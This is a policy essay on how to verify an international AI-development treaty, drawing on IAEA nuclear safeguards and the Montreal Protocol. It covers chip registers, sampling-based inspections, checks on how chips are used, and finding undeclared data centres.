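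Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday raise some objections to their own plan. Governments may lack the patience to cooperate for a decade, and the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. The plan would also leave today's models in use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on existing models, and a larger supply of fast, cheap inference chips would let more people run systems like them.

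An inference-only chip could be a good replacement for a business that wants to use AI, but it offers little to a developer that hopes to profit from the next model. DuPont could switch from selling CFCs to selling their successors, whereas a frontier developer would have to rely on revenue from its existing products for ten years. Nvidia and other chip designers would have something new to sell, so they may be easier to persuade than the model developers.

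### A longer timetable

The main scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, spreads the stages over a decade. In this scenario, called Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen.

In Gan's summary, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the verified pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors audit data centres, and developers train only in audited clusters. Other countries that run major AI programmes or make chip parts would join later, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

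Like the Montreal Protocol, Plan A has dates and stages, but it lets the quantities it controls keep growing. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a rule that would limit the growth of computing and robot production to fourfold a year. The American cap in 2032 would be 5 billion H100 equivalents. The reviewer largely supports the plan but expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would erode China's lead, and the United States would reject one based on how many robots each country had when it signed.

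Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes the growth in computing power under Plan A. It puts the pause in software progress at about 2030 and expects total compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, developers could use 10,000 times as much hardware to build superintelligence, and AI systems could improve their successors much faster than they would have without a deal. The reviewer is less worried, because researchers would also have spent those years learning how to make AI safe.

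Both points may be right, but the growth in hardware would also let a cheater catch up faster as the pause went on. In Gan's example, where compute doubles every six months, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch the leader. One that starts two years later needs less than six months. In a pause planned to last five years, the time needed to catch up would be shrinking for most of that period.

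*Additional research for Plan A* suggests an alternative that would also slow hardware, limiting progress mainly by limiting compute, and says it might be easier to enforce. It would also give up much of the economic growth that Plan A relies on to keep voters' support, including an American "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 in 2032. Governments would have to ask for more sacrifice at the start, but the agreement would be safer to leave in place.

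## Counting declared chips and data centres

A freeze on AI training would depend on declarations that rival governments can check. Nuclear inspectors have checked declarations for more than sixty years, and much of the work is bookkeeping. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but companies have already sold millions of them without a public record, and owners often replace and resell them.

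### How nuclear accounting works

Before the IAEA existed, some countries that exported reactors sent their own inspectors to check how buyers used them. The IAEA applied its first procedures in 1959, to a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium, according to *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020). *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after the NPT took effect, safeguards agreements also provided explicitly for seals and cameras.

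A state first declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check this opening stock. Each facility then records what enters and leaves. The state reports these changes to the IAEA, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened.

About once a year, a nuclear facility counts and measures everything it holds. It gives the IAEA an itemised list of the material's type, quantity, form and location (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors count the items, measure a random sample and send some material to a laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

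The facility then closes its books for the period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 290 and finds 506 at the end. The balance is 500 + 300 − 290 − 506, so 4 kilograms are unaccounted for, or half a significant quantity. The cause could be theft, measurement error or material stuck in the pipes. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kilograms of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had built up inside the equipment by 1994.

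The same sum is simpler for chips. A site that starts with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships 9,000 and counts 102,950 at the end is short by exactly 50. The owner cannot attribute the shortfall to measurement error and has to explain where each of the 50 went.

### How often inspectors visit, and what it costs

A yearly balance would be too slow for material that a state could quickly put into a bomb. The IAEA's detection deadlines, which it calls timeliness goals, are one month, three months or a year, depending on the material. Inspectors make extra visits between the annual counts to meet the shorter deadlines.

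In July 2025, the agency sent Iran a letter reminding it of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by June 2026, after nearly a year without access, the agency had lost its "continuity of knowledge", meaning that it could no longer vouch for where the material was. If inspectors return, they will have to account for the stock from scratch.

An AI treaty could set different goals for how quickly inspectors should detect missing chips, such as one month for large clusters with fast connections and a year for chips in sealed storage. Inspectors would have some time to find them because training a frontier model takes weeks or months. With monthly visits, they could discover a theft when a 90-day run was no more than about a third complete.

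The IAEA works with modest resources. Around 2022 its safeguards department had some 870 staff, including about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent to sites, according to the IAEA. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that the agency visited more than 1,400 facilities and other locations that year.

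The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39% of the operational regular budget. Member states froze the agency's regular budget without allowing for inflation, and many pay late. In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

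An AI inspectorate should have more reliable funding, which the chip trade could provide. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. The IAEA's annual verification budget is about 6% of that, so a small fee on each new chip could pay for a large inspectorate.

Hiring inspectors may be harder. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the $80,000 to $130,000 that international inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn at frontier AI companies. But an inspector who matches serial numbers doesn't need to know how to build a frontier model. The pay gap matters more for inspectors who have to judge what a developer is doing with its chips.

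### Following a chip from the factory

Chip accounting would ideally start at the factory, where the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number in a registry after its final test. Seller and buyer would both report every later sale, and the registry would investigate any sale that only one of them reported. The IAEA compares reports of nuclear shipments in much the same way.

A site's declaration would list its chips by serial number, type and location. Scher and colleagues also want parties to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because a mixed site is harder to monitor. They admit that separating the equipment might take more effort than the easier monitoring justifies.

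| Nuclear accounting | Counterpart for chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of opening stock | List of all chips and their sites | No complete record of past sales exists |
| Records of receipts and shipments | Register of sales, with reports from buyer and seller | Chips change hands often, and some owners are small |
| Seals | Seals on server cabinets and stored chips | Staff must open cabinets for repairs |
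| Cameras | Cameras at doors and loading bays | A person can carry a chip in a bag |
| Annual count and inspections | Visits to check serial numbers | Checking a chip may mean switching off a server |

Cameras at a data centre's exits would reveal less about a company's work than cameras among the servers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a similar approach in arms control, in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors could likewise monitor the few plants that package advanced AI chips and count the chips before they are shipped to buyers around the world.

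That would not cover the chips that companies have already sold. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but these are often server makers and resellers, so it may not know who the final owner is. The nearest nuclear precedent is South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly building and dismantling six bombs. Inspectors went through years of operating records from its enrichment plant to judge whether it had declared all the uranium it had made. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare declarations with factory and shipping records. The comparison would be least reliable for smuggled chips, because the people who handled them had reason to falsify the paperwork.

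Chip failures would create another gap. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have around 9,000 faults a year. Many faulty chips work again after a restart or repair, but a state could cheat by reporting a few hundred working chips as broken and moving them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would therefore keep every broken chip on the register until inspectors had seen it destroyed. A manufacturer that took back a faulty chip under warranty would also have to report it.

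Resale is a bigger change from nuclear practice. Plutonium has no open second-hand market, but a bankrupt cloud company may sell thousands of chips to dozens of buyers. A chip register would have to work somewhat like a vehicle register, with the last recorded owner responsible for a chip until someone else accepted it. That rule would give sellers a reason to report sales promptly.

### How many chips to check

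Inspectors could choose serial numbers at random from a site's declaration and ask to see those chips, instead of checking every chip. The site must submit its list before they choose, and nobody should move chips during the visit. Otherwise the owner could make up for missing chips with ones borrowed from another site.

Let *N* be the number of declared chips, *d* the number missing and *n* the number that inspectors check. Each missing chip escapes the sample with a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*. The probability that all of them escape is therefore about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If inspectors accept a 10% risk of finding no gap, the number of checks is:

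n ≈ N(1 − 0.1^(1/d))

The table applies this to a site that declares 100,000 chips. The last column replaces 0.1 with 0.01.

| Chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 7 | 14 |
| 3,200 | 72 | 144 |
| 320 | 717 | 1,429 |
| 79 | 2,873 | 5,663 |

Under the earlier assumptions, 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 320 could complete one of 10^24. A limit a hundred times lower therefore requires about a hundred times as many checks. If each check took five minutes, one inspector would need a little over half an hour for the higher limit and 60 hours for the lower one. Two inspectors could still finish the checks for the lower limit at this site in about four working days.

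The IAEA also uses an approximate formula to set its sample sizes. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that, in cases relevant to safeguards, the formula gives at most three more checks than the exact calculation. The formula is less precise when a large share of the stock is missing. If 32,000 chips were missing from this site, for example, six checks would be enough.

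Nuclear sampling has complications that chips would mostly avoid. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) explains that the IAEA's plans assume all the items in a group originally held the same mass of nuclear material. Real items vary, but two chips of the same model are close to identical. Nuclear inspectors also have to decide how large a difference between the declared and measured amounts should count as an alarm, whereas a chip's serial number either matches the declaration or doesn't.

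A matching label does not prove that a chip is genuine, because an owner could move the label to a cheaper chip or leave a dummy in place of the real one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* suggests checking chips for tampering as well as counting them, and says this should be easy if the chips are designed to show tampering. Each H100 already contains a unique cryptographic key that can confirm it is genuine Nvidia hardware, so an inspector could test the chip in addition to reading its label.

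The number of servers inspectors need to check would also depend on how a thief removed the chips. H100s often come eight to a server, so 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers. If a thief took one chip from each of 320 servers, inspectors who examined complete servers would need to check only about 90 for a 90% chance of finding a gap. If the thief instead took 40 complete servers and left convincing dummies, inspectors would need to check about 700 for the same chance of finding a dummy, so a careful inspectorate would plan for this case.

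Inspectors could spread the checks over several visits. Three monthly visits with about 240 random checks each would give the same 90% overall chance of detecting the loss of 320 chips, provided the chips stayed missing. Inspectors would also have a chance of discovering the loss in the first month.

Checking electricity use is cheaper but cruder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing a site's power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips, mainly to detect undeclared ones. At a site with 100,000 declared H100s, another 32,000 would raise the draw by about a third, which would be hard to overlook, but another 320 would raise it by only 0.3%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide.

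### Checking location from a distance

Location checks could help keep a register accurate between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with its built-in key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives over fibre 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because they cannot speed up the signal.

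This could show that a chip declared in Texas is not in Shanghai, but not which building it is in. It would fail if someone extracted the chip's key and used it to respond from another machine. A chip that is switched off cannot respond, so the treaty would need to set how long an owner could leave one offline before inspectors came to look for it.

The main push for location checks has come from American export controls. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require these checks on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. The bill was still pending at the start of 2026. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027, sponsors will have to introduce it again.

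The closest thing to a large trial is a commercial project. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing software that data centre operators could choose to install to monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. The software can help honest owners find their own equipment, but smugglers would not install it.

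China is unlikely to accept a system that American companies control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A treaty would probably need servers that both sides could inspect and software that reported only a chip's location.

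### Which IAEA tools transfer to AI

Krawec looked at 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and considered possible AI counterparts for each. She judged these counterparts by technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how soon they could come into use. Many of the IAEA's tools measure nuclear material directly, which limits their use for AI. Krawec discussed three other tools in detail.

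She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and other material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they cover. An AI version could add patents and shipping data on computer hardware. Independent researchers could build it without permission from a government or a developer.

Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States can already report more to the IAEA than their agreements require, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers publish safety documents about new models and could add the results of outside audits or summaries of the computing power they used. But a company can stop reporting whenever it becomes inconvenient.

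Itemised hardware inventories receive a low rating. Companies would submit them in confidence, listing chips, memory, networking equipment and even cooling systems. Krawec considers the idea sound, but nobody has the authority to demand them across borders. A treaty could create that authority.

Krawec's ratings are therefore useful for deciding what to do before a treaty exists, but they are a poor guide to what the treaty should contain. An inventory with random checks could show that 320 chips had left a building, which a database of news reports could never do. She does recommend combining public information, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements so that one source can reveal errors in another, which is how the IAEA already works.

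Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to each other. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring of AI computing, with site visits as a backstop. But their data cover which methods negotiators chose, not how much cheating each method caught.

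### Would national reports be enough?

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate. Each government reports its annual production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year. Most parties also have to license imports and exports. The secretariat can compare what the importing and exporting countries report, and the Multilateral Fund requires independent checks of some countries' figures before it releases more money.

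Import and export licences would transfer well to AI chips. Licensing lets governments stop a suspicious shipment before it leaves, and only a few countries make the most advanced chips. Customs officers could also record serial numbers, which would make it much easier to match exports with imports than it is for gases, which traders can mix or relabel.

The annual reports would be much too slow. A government would not have to report a January shipment until September of the following year, by which time 32,000 H100s could have completed about seven successive runs of 10^26 FLOP. Ozone officials can tolerate such delays because a few months of extra CFC production does limited harm. They can also check the reports against independent atmospheric measurements, although it took years to detect the illegal CFC-11 this way, whereas missing chips leave no comparable trace.

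National reports and licences could support a first stage in which countries only declared their chips, since governments would have less to gain by lying before any limit applied. Once a treaty restricted training, governments would need inspectors who could visit the sites. Even then, counting would cover only what states had declared. The IAEA had the same problem in 2025 with 63 of the 138 countries that had accepted both full safeguards and the Additional Protocol. According to El Balad, the agency could vouch only for these 63 countries' declared nuclear material because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material.

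## Checking what declared chips are used for

A chip register can show that all of a data centre's chips are still there, but not what the owner is doing with them. For nuclear material, inspectors can mostly rely on checking that it is still there, because a state has to remove plutonium from storage before it can build a bomb with it. But a chip owner can break an AI treaty without moving any chips. The owner of 32,000 H100s could stop serving customers for 90 days, train a forbidden model with 10^26 FLOP and still pass monthly checks of serial numbers.

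Nuclear inspectors can check how an enrichment plant is used, even though the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, because enrichment leaves physical traces. In early 2023 the IAEA found particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, although Iran had declared only 60%. Missile inspectors could also rely on physical evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which a US-Soviet treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. A chip keeps no comparable trace of its past work, so inspectors would need records and measurements made while the work is being done.

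### Four claims to confirm

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain in detail how inspectors might get this evidence. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on 18 expert interviews but has not gone through peer review. They divide the task into four claims that inspectors have to confirm:

- Each declared job is what the owner says it is.
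- The declared jobs comply with the treaty's rules.
- The declared chips did no other large jobs.
- The state has no large groups of hidden chips.

A cheating state needs to defeat only the weakest check, so strong evidence for three claims cannot make up for weak evidence for the fourth. Finding hidden chips requires different methods from checking how known chips are used. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months, because much smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error.

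### Work logs and re-computation

Checks on use would start with a log in which the owner lists every large job, the chips it ran on and how long it took. For a training run, the log would also include the code, the data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use for billing. A summary of chip-hours reveals how much computing a customer buys, while a full training log contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Either record would contain only the owner's claims, so it could not by itself prove how the chips were used.

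Inspectors can test the log by repeating part of the work. They pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random and redo the training between them. If the result matches the later checkpoint, apart from small random differences between chips, the recorded steps do produce that model. For a model already in service, they could rerun a random sample of users' questions and compare the answers. They would do this in a trusted cluster, a small computing centre that both sides have secured, and would learn only whether the results matched.

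A match does not prove that the owner did the work as described, since someone might construct a false record that passes the test. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest extra conditions, such as requiring the developer to start from verifiably random numbers and process the training data in a random order. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. Random ordering also fails when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is now common in frontier training.

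### Power, network traffic and links between chips

Even a perfect match would not show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors can compare the declared jobs with the chips' total working time:

unexplained chip-hours = active chip-hours − chip-hours the declared jobs needed

Electricity meters can show when the chips were active. Inspectors would find it harder to tell how long a job needed, because chips can run at anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of their top speed, depending on the work. An owner who ran a job more efficiently than inspectors assumed would have time left for a secret one. If inspectors assumed high efficiency to guard against this, an honest owner with badly tuned software would appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest giving these owners technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

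Power readings can help identify the type of job that chips are running while revealing little about the model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software using power, network and chip-activity data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software on owners who try to disguise their work. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, many methods of this kind are likely to be easy to fool. The survey proposes a stronger version in which an inspector reviews the code once, confirms that the chips are running a finished model and records their power draw. Later readings should stay close to that baseline.

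Network taps, devices that copy data passing between servers, would give more detailed evidence but could also capture parts of the model and its training data. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has worked out how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared job. Tapping the faster links between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware.

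Inspectors could avoid much of this analysis by limiting the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes pods of about 128 chips, with fast connections within each pod and very slow ones to anything outside it. A pod could still answer written questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not exchange updates with other pods fast enough for an ordinary large training run. Inspectors would examine the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The survey describes this as one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon, though the limits might prevent a pod from serving images or video.

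The value of pods depends on the treaty's threshold. A pod of 128 H100s working alone at 40% of top speed would need about 62 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than eight months for one of 10^24. Training methods that need less communication could also make bandwidth limits less effective. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, so treaty members would need to review the bandwidth limits regularly.

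### Secure functions inside chips

A chip could also produce its own evidence. Secure boot restricts it to approved system software, which could sign a certificate recording each job. Confidential computing protects code and data even from the operator of the machine, so an inspector could use it to run an agreed test on a model and receive only the result. If these features were secure enough, they would give the most precise evidence of any method while revealing very little else.

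Nvidia's H100 has versions of both, but they protect cloud customers and were not built to resist a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Security certificates provide only limited assurance. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion if the existing features prove inadequate. Ansari adds that, as of April 2026, confidential computing on such chips did not support jobs that run across several chips, as frontier training does. Ansari also cites an estimate that governance functions built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

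It might be quicker to place a separate secure processor beside each existing chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. Ansari argues that the protection need not be perfect if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA seals. A state with a specialised laboratory might be able to alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. A flaw inserted at the factory would be more serious, because every chip in the production run would have it.

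### Interviews and staff reporting

Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a false declaration. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. If all of them go, a visit does not identify anyone as an informant. Inspectors could ask whether particular statements in the declaration match what each employee has seen. The two sides could agree in advance on which questions would expose trade secrets.

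These interviews could begin with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that used a small, loyal team and watched it closely. They will also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the research. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, though a third country may find their evidence hard to check.

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification: chip functions, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence. If fully developed, each would address all four claims. The layers also protect one another. For example, a state that wanted to defeat the security on its chips would need engineers to do it, and one of them might reveal it.

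The layers are not completely independent, however. Suppose network taps and power sensors each have a 70% chance of exposing a violation. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 91%. But both may rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data. If there is a 20% chance that someone has compromised those clusters, causing both methods to fail, the overall chance of detection falls to 73%. A treaty body should therefore avoid sending all its evidence through the same equipment.

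### What works today

| Method | Already in use or tested | Still missing for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Work logs | Cloud companies keep them for billing | Protection against false entries, and coverage of companies' own chips |
| Re-computation | Limited experiments on AI training | Trusted clusters and reliable tests for false records |
| Power and network readings | Recognition of training at cooperative sites | Tests against deception, and known error rates |
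| Limits on links | Suitable networking technology, which needs minor changes | Limits strict enough to stop training without crippling permitted work |
| Secure chip functions | A British government pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic | Security against states, and coverage of whole clusters |
| Interviews and staff reporting | Long use in regulation and arms control | Evidence that they work when a government organises the cheating |

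Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related methods by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Physical inspection is ready now, but secure counters for recording a chip's operations and reliable ways to prove how a developer trained a model still need research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that most methods need years of work, but that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. An early treaty would therefore probably need more intrusive inspections than a later one.

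### One training run from notice to close

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and requires notice of smaller ones. A developer declares that it will train a 400-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. The run would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion). The site has 20,000 H100s. At 40% of top speed, 16,000 of them would finish the run in about 87 days while the other 4,000 served customers. Several of the tools used in this example exist only as designs.

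Before the run, inspectors check the chips and cables and install sealed power meters. The developer gives them a digital fingerprint of its code, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the code but would no longer match if anyone changed it. The inspectors and the developer also generate the model's random starting numbers together, so the developer cannot choose convenient ones.

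During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint about every two hours and submits a fingerprint of each one. The checkpoints divide the run into roughly 1,000 intervals. Inspectors wait until they have received the fingerprints, then choose 20 intervals at random to repeat. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat them in about four weeks. If a tenth of the intervals were false, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred were false, the chance would be 18%. Repeating 20 intervals is therefore much more likely to expose an invented run than a small alteration to a real one.

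When a result does not match, inspectors repeat the check and ask for an explanation, since a faulty chip could have caused the mismatch. They can also ask staff about the job.

After 90 days, the inspectors account for the site's 1.8 million chip-days (20,000 chips × 90 days). Training takes up about 1.39 million and customers' work 360,000, which leaves around 50,000 for repairs and idle time. The power meters should show low consumption for those remaining chip-days. If the inspectors' estimates could be wrong by 5% of the total, 90,000 chip-days might still be hidden, enough for a secret run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3% of this treaty's limit but three times the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

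Finally, the trusted cluster runs any safety tests the treaty requires on the finished model. The inspectors report whether the developer complied and close the case. An encrypted copy of the log could stay at the site under both sides' seals, in case someone later develops a better test for false records.

### How much to show a rival

Inspectors who follow a run this closely could learn a lot about a rival's most valuable technology. War on the Rocks compares the problem with the 1963 test-ban talks, which stalled when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, rather than technical calculations, about how much doubt a government could accept when inspections were also opportunities for espionage. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, and the two countries went on to conduct more than 1,000 of them.

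The article, published in August 2026, argues that better monitoring of AI can also expose more sensitive information. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to draw conclusions from apparently harmless data. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. Governments also have to consider what a rival could later learn from the same data with better software. But restricting the data leaves some doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more inspections.

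War on the Rocks concludes that the inspected state must be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promises. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined government.

Baker and colleagues propose practical ways to check what declared chips are used for. Both sides could use meters and taps built to the same simple, published design. They could watch the devices being assembled and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. The devices would have no internet connection. At a trusted cluster, the inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected state would control the room around them and everything that left it. The cluster could be restricted to yes-or-no answers about compliance.

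Yes-or-no answers give strong protection against model theft. One answer a week reveals at most 52 bits of information a year, whereas a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 6.4 trillion bits. The answers are less effective against the kind of inference War on the Rocks warns about, because their timing could still reveal when a laboratory was training. Reporting on fixed dates, whether or not a run was under way, would help. Deleting old data would also help, but inspectors could not then re-examine a suspicious run with better tests.

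Inspectors who received only such answers would also struggle to follow up on an odd result. An AI auditor could investigate further inside the cluster, and the two sides could erase its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when AI systems would be reliable enough for this. After the attack on Hugging Face, governments may be even less willing to give an AI system access to their most secret models.

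Negotiators may be tempted to exempt military data centres, much as earlier negotiators exempted underground nuclear tests. The harm would depend on the size of the exemption and the treaty's compute limit. If each country could keep 3,000 H100s exempt from checks on their use, those chips would need more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only about ten days for one of 10^24. Inspectors would still have to count the chips at military sites to confirm that no country had exceeded its allowance.

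## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

A state can pass every check at its declared sites while breaking a treaty elsewhere. During the 1980s Iraq, a party to the NPT, passed regular IAEA inspections while secretly working on a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the programme came to light only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned.

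### How Iraq changed nuclear inspection

Baker, who later led the RAND study on checking declared chips, collects experts' explanations for the gap in the original safeguards. The negotiators of the early 1970s expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought most countries lacked the skill to build one. They also believed that states would never let inspectors go wherever they liked, and that the IAEA had no good way to look for hidden plants. Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed that the first assumption was wrong, and the others had become weaker over time.

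The IAEA began by using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. In 1997 its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, which extends what states must declare beyond nuclear material to uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, some research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. An undeclared centrifuge workshop is therefore a breach even if no uranium has ever entered it.

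Inspectors can visit the places on this list with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories check it for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. If the samples don't settle the question, inspectors can ask to use other instruments. A state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the inspectors at a neighbouring location or by other means.

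The Additional Protocol's main weakness is that each state chooses whether to accept it, so a government that plans to cheat can stay out. The IAEA is also slow to reach firm conclusions under it. In 2021 the agency was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with full safeguards and the Additional Protocol had undeclared material, almost the same share as in 2025. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the first problem by putting the Protocol's inspection powers in the original text.

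### Natanz and the value of a tip

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near the town of Natanz. Western intelligence agencies were probably watching the site already. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant and a far larger underground plant under construction.

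Iran said it had not been obliged to declare the plant yet, and it was probably right, because its agreement required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon found that Iran had clearly breached the agreement by failing to report uranium it had imported and processed. Iran then agreed to declare new facilities as soon as it decided to build them. An AI treaty should set a similarly early deadline, such as the day a company orders the chips or applies for a grid connection.

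Inspectors also wanted to see a workshop in Tehran where Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran delayed their visit and renovated the building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Inspectors knew where to look because of the tip, and the samples gave them evidence that other governments could accept.

Baker concludes that the IAEA cannot replace tips from intelligence agencies, because it has no comparable way of finding secret plants. But agencies can be wrong or have political motives. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supplied by the United States about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded Iraq about two weeks later and found no active nuclear programme. An AI inspectorate would also need enough independence to reject false intelligence. That independence might be harder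 to keep, since the United States and China would be both its best sources and the main countries it inspects.

### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

By the end of October 2025, 194 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had reported their data for 2024, according to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). But the largest known breach did not appear in national reports, and scientists found it by measuring the air.

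CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a roughly known rate, so scientists can work out how much people must be releasing:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount that broke down

Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and that a fiftieth of it, or 110,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, the world must have emitted 60,000 tonnes. Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades.

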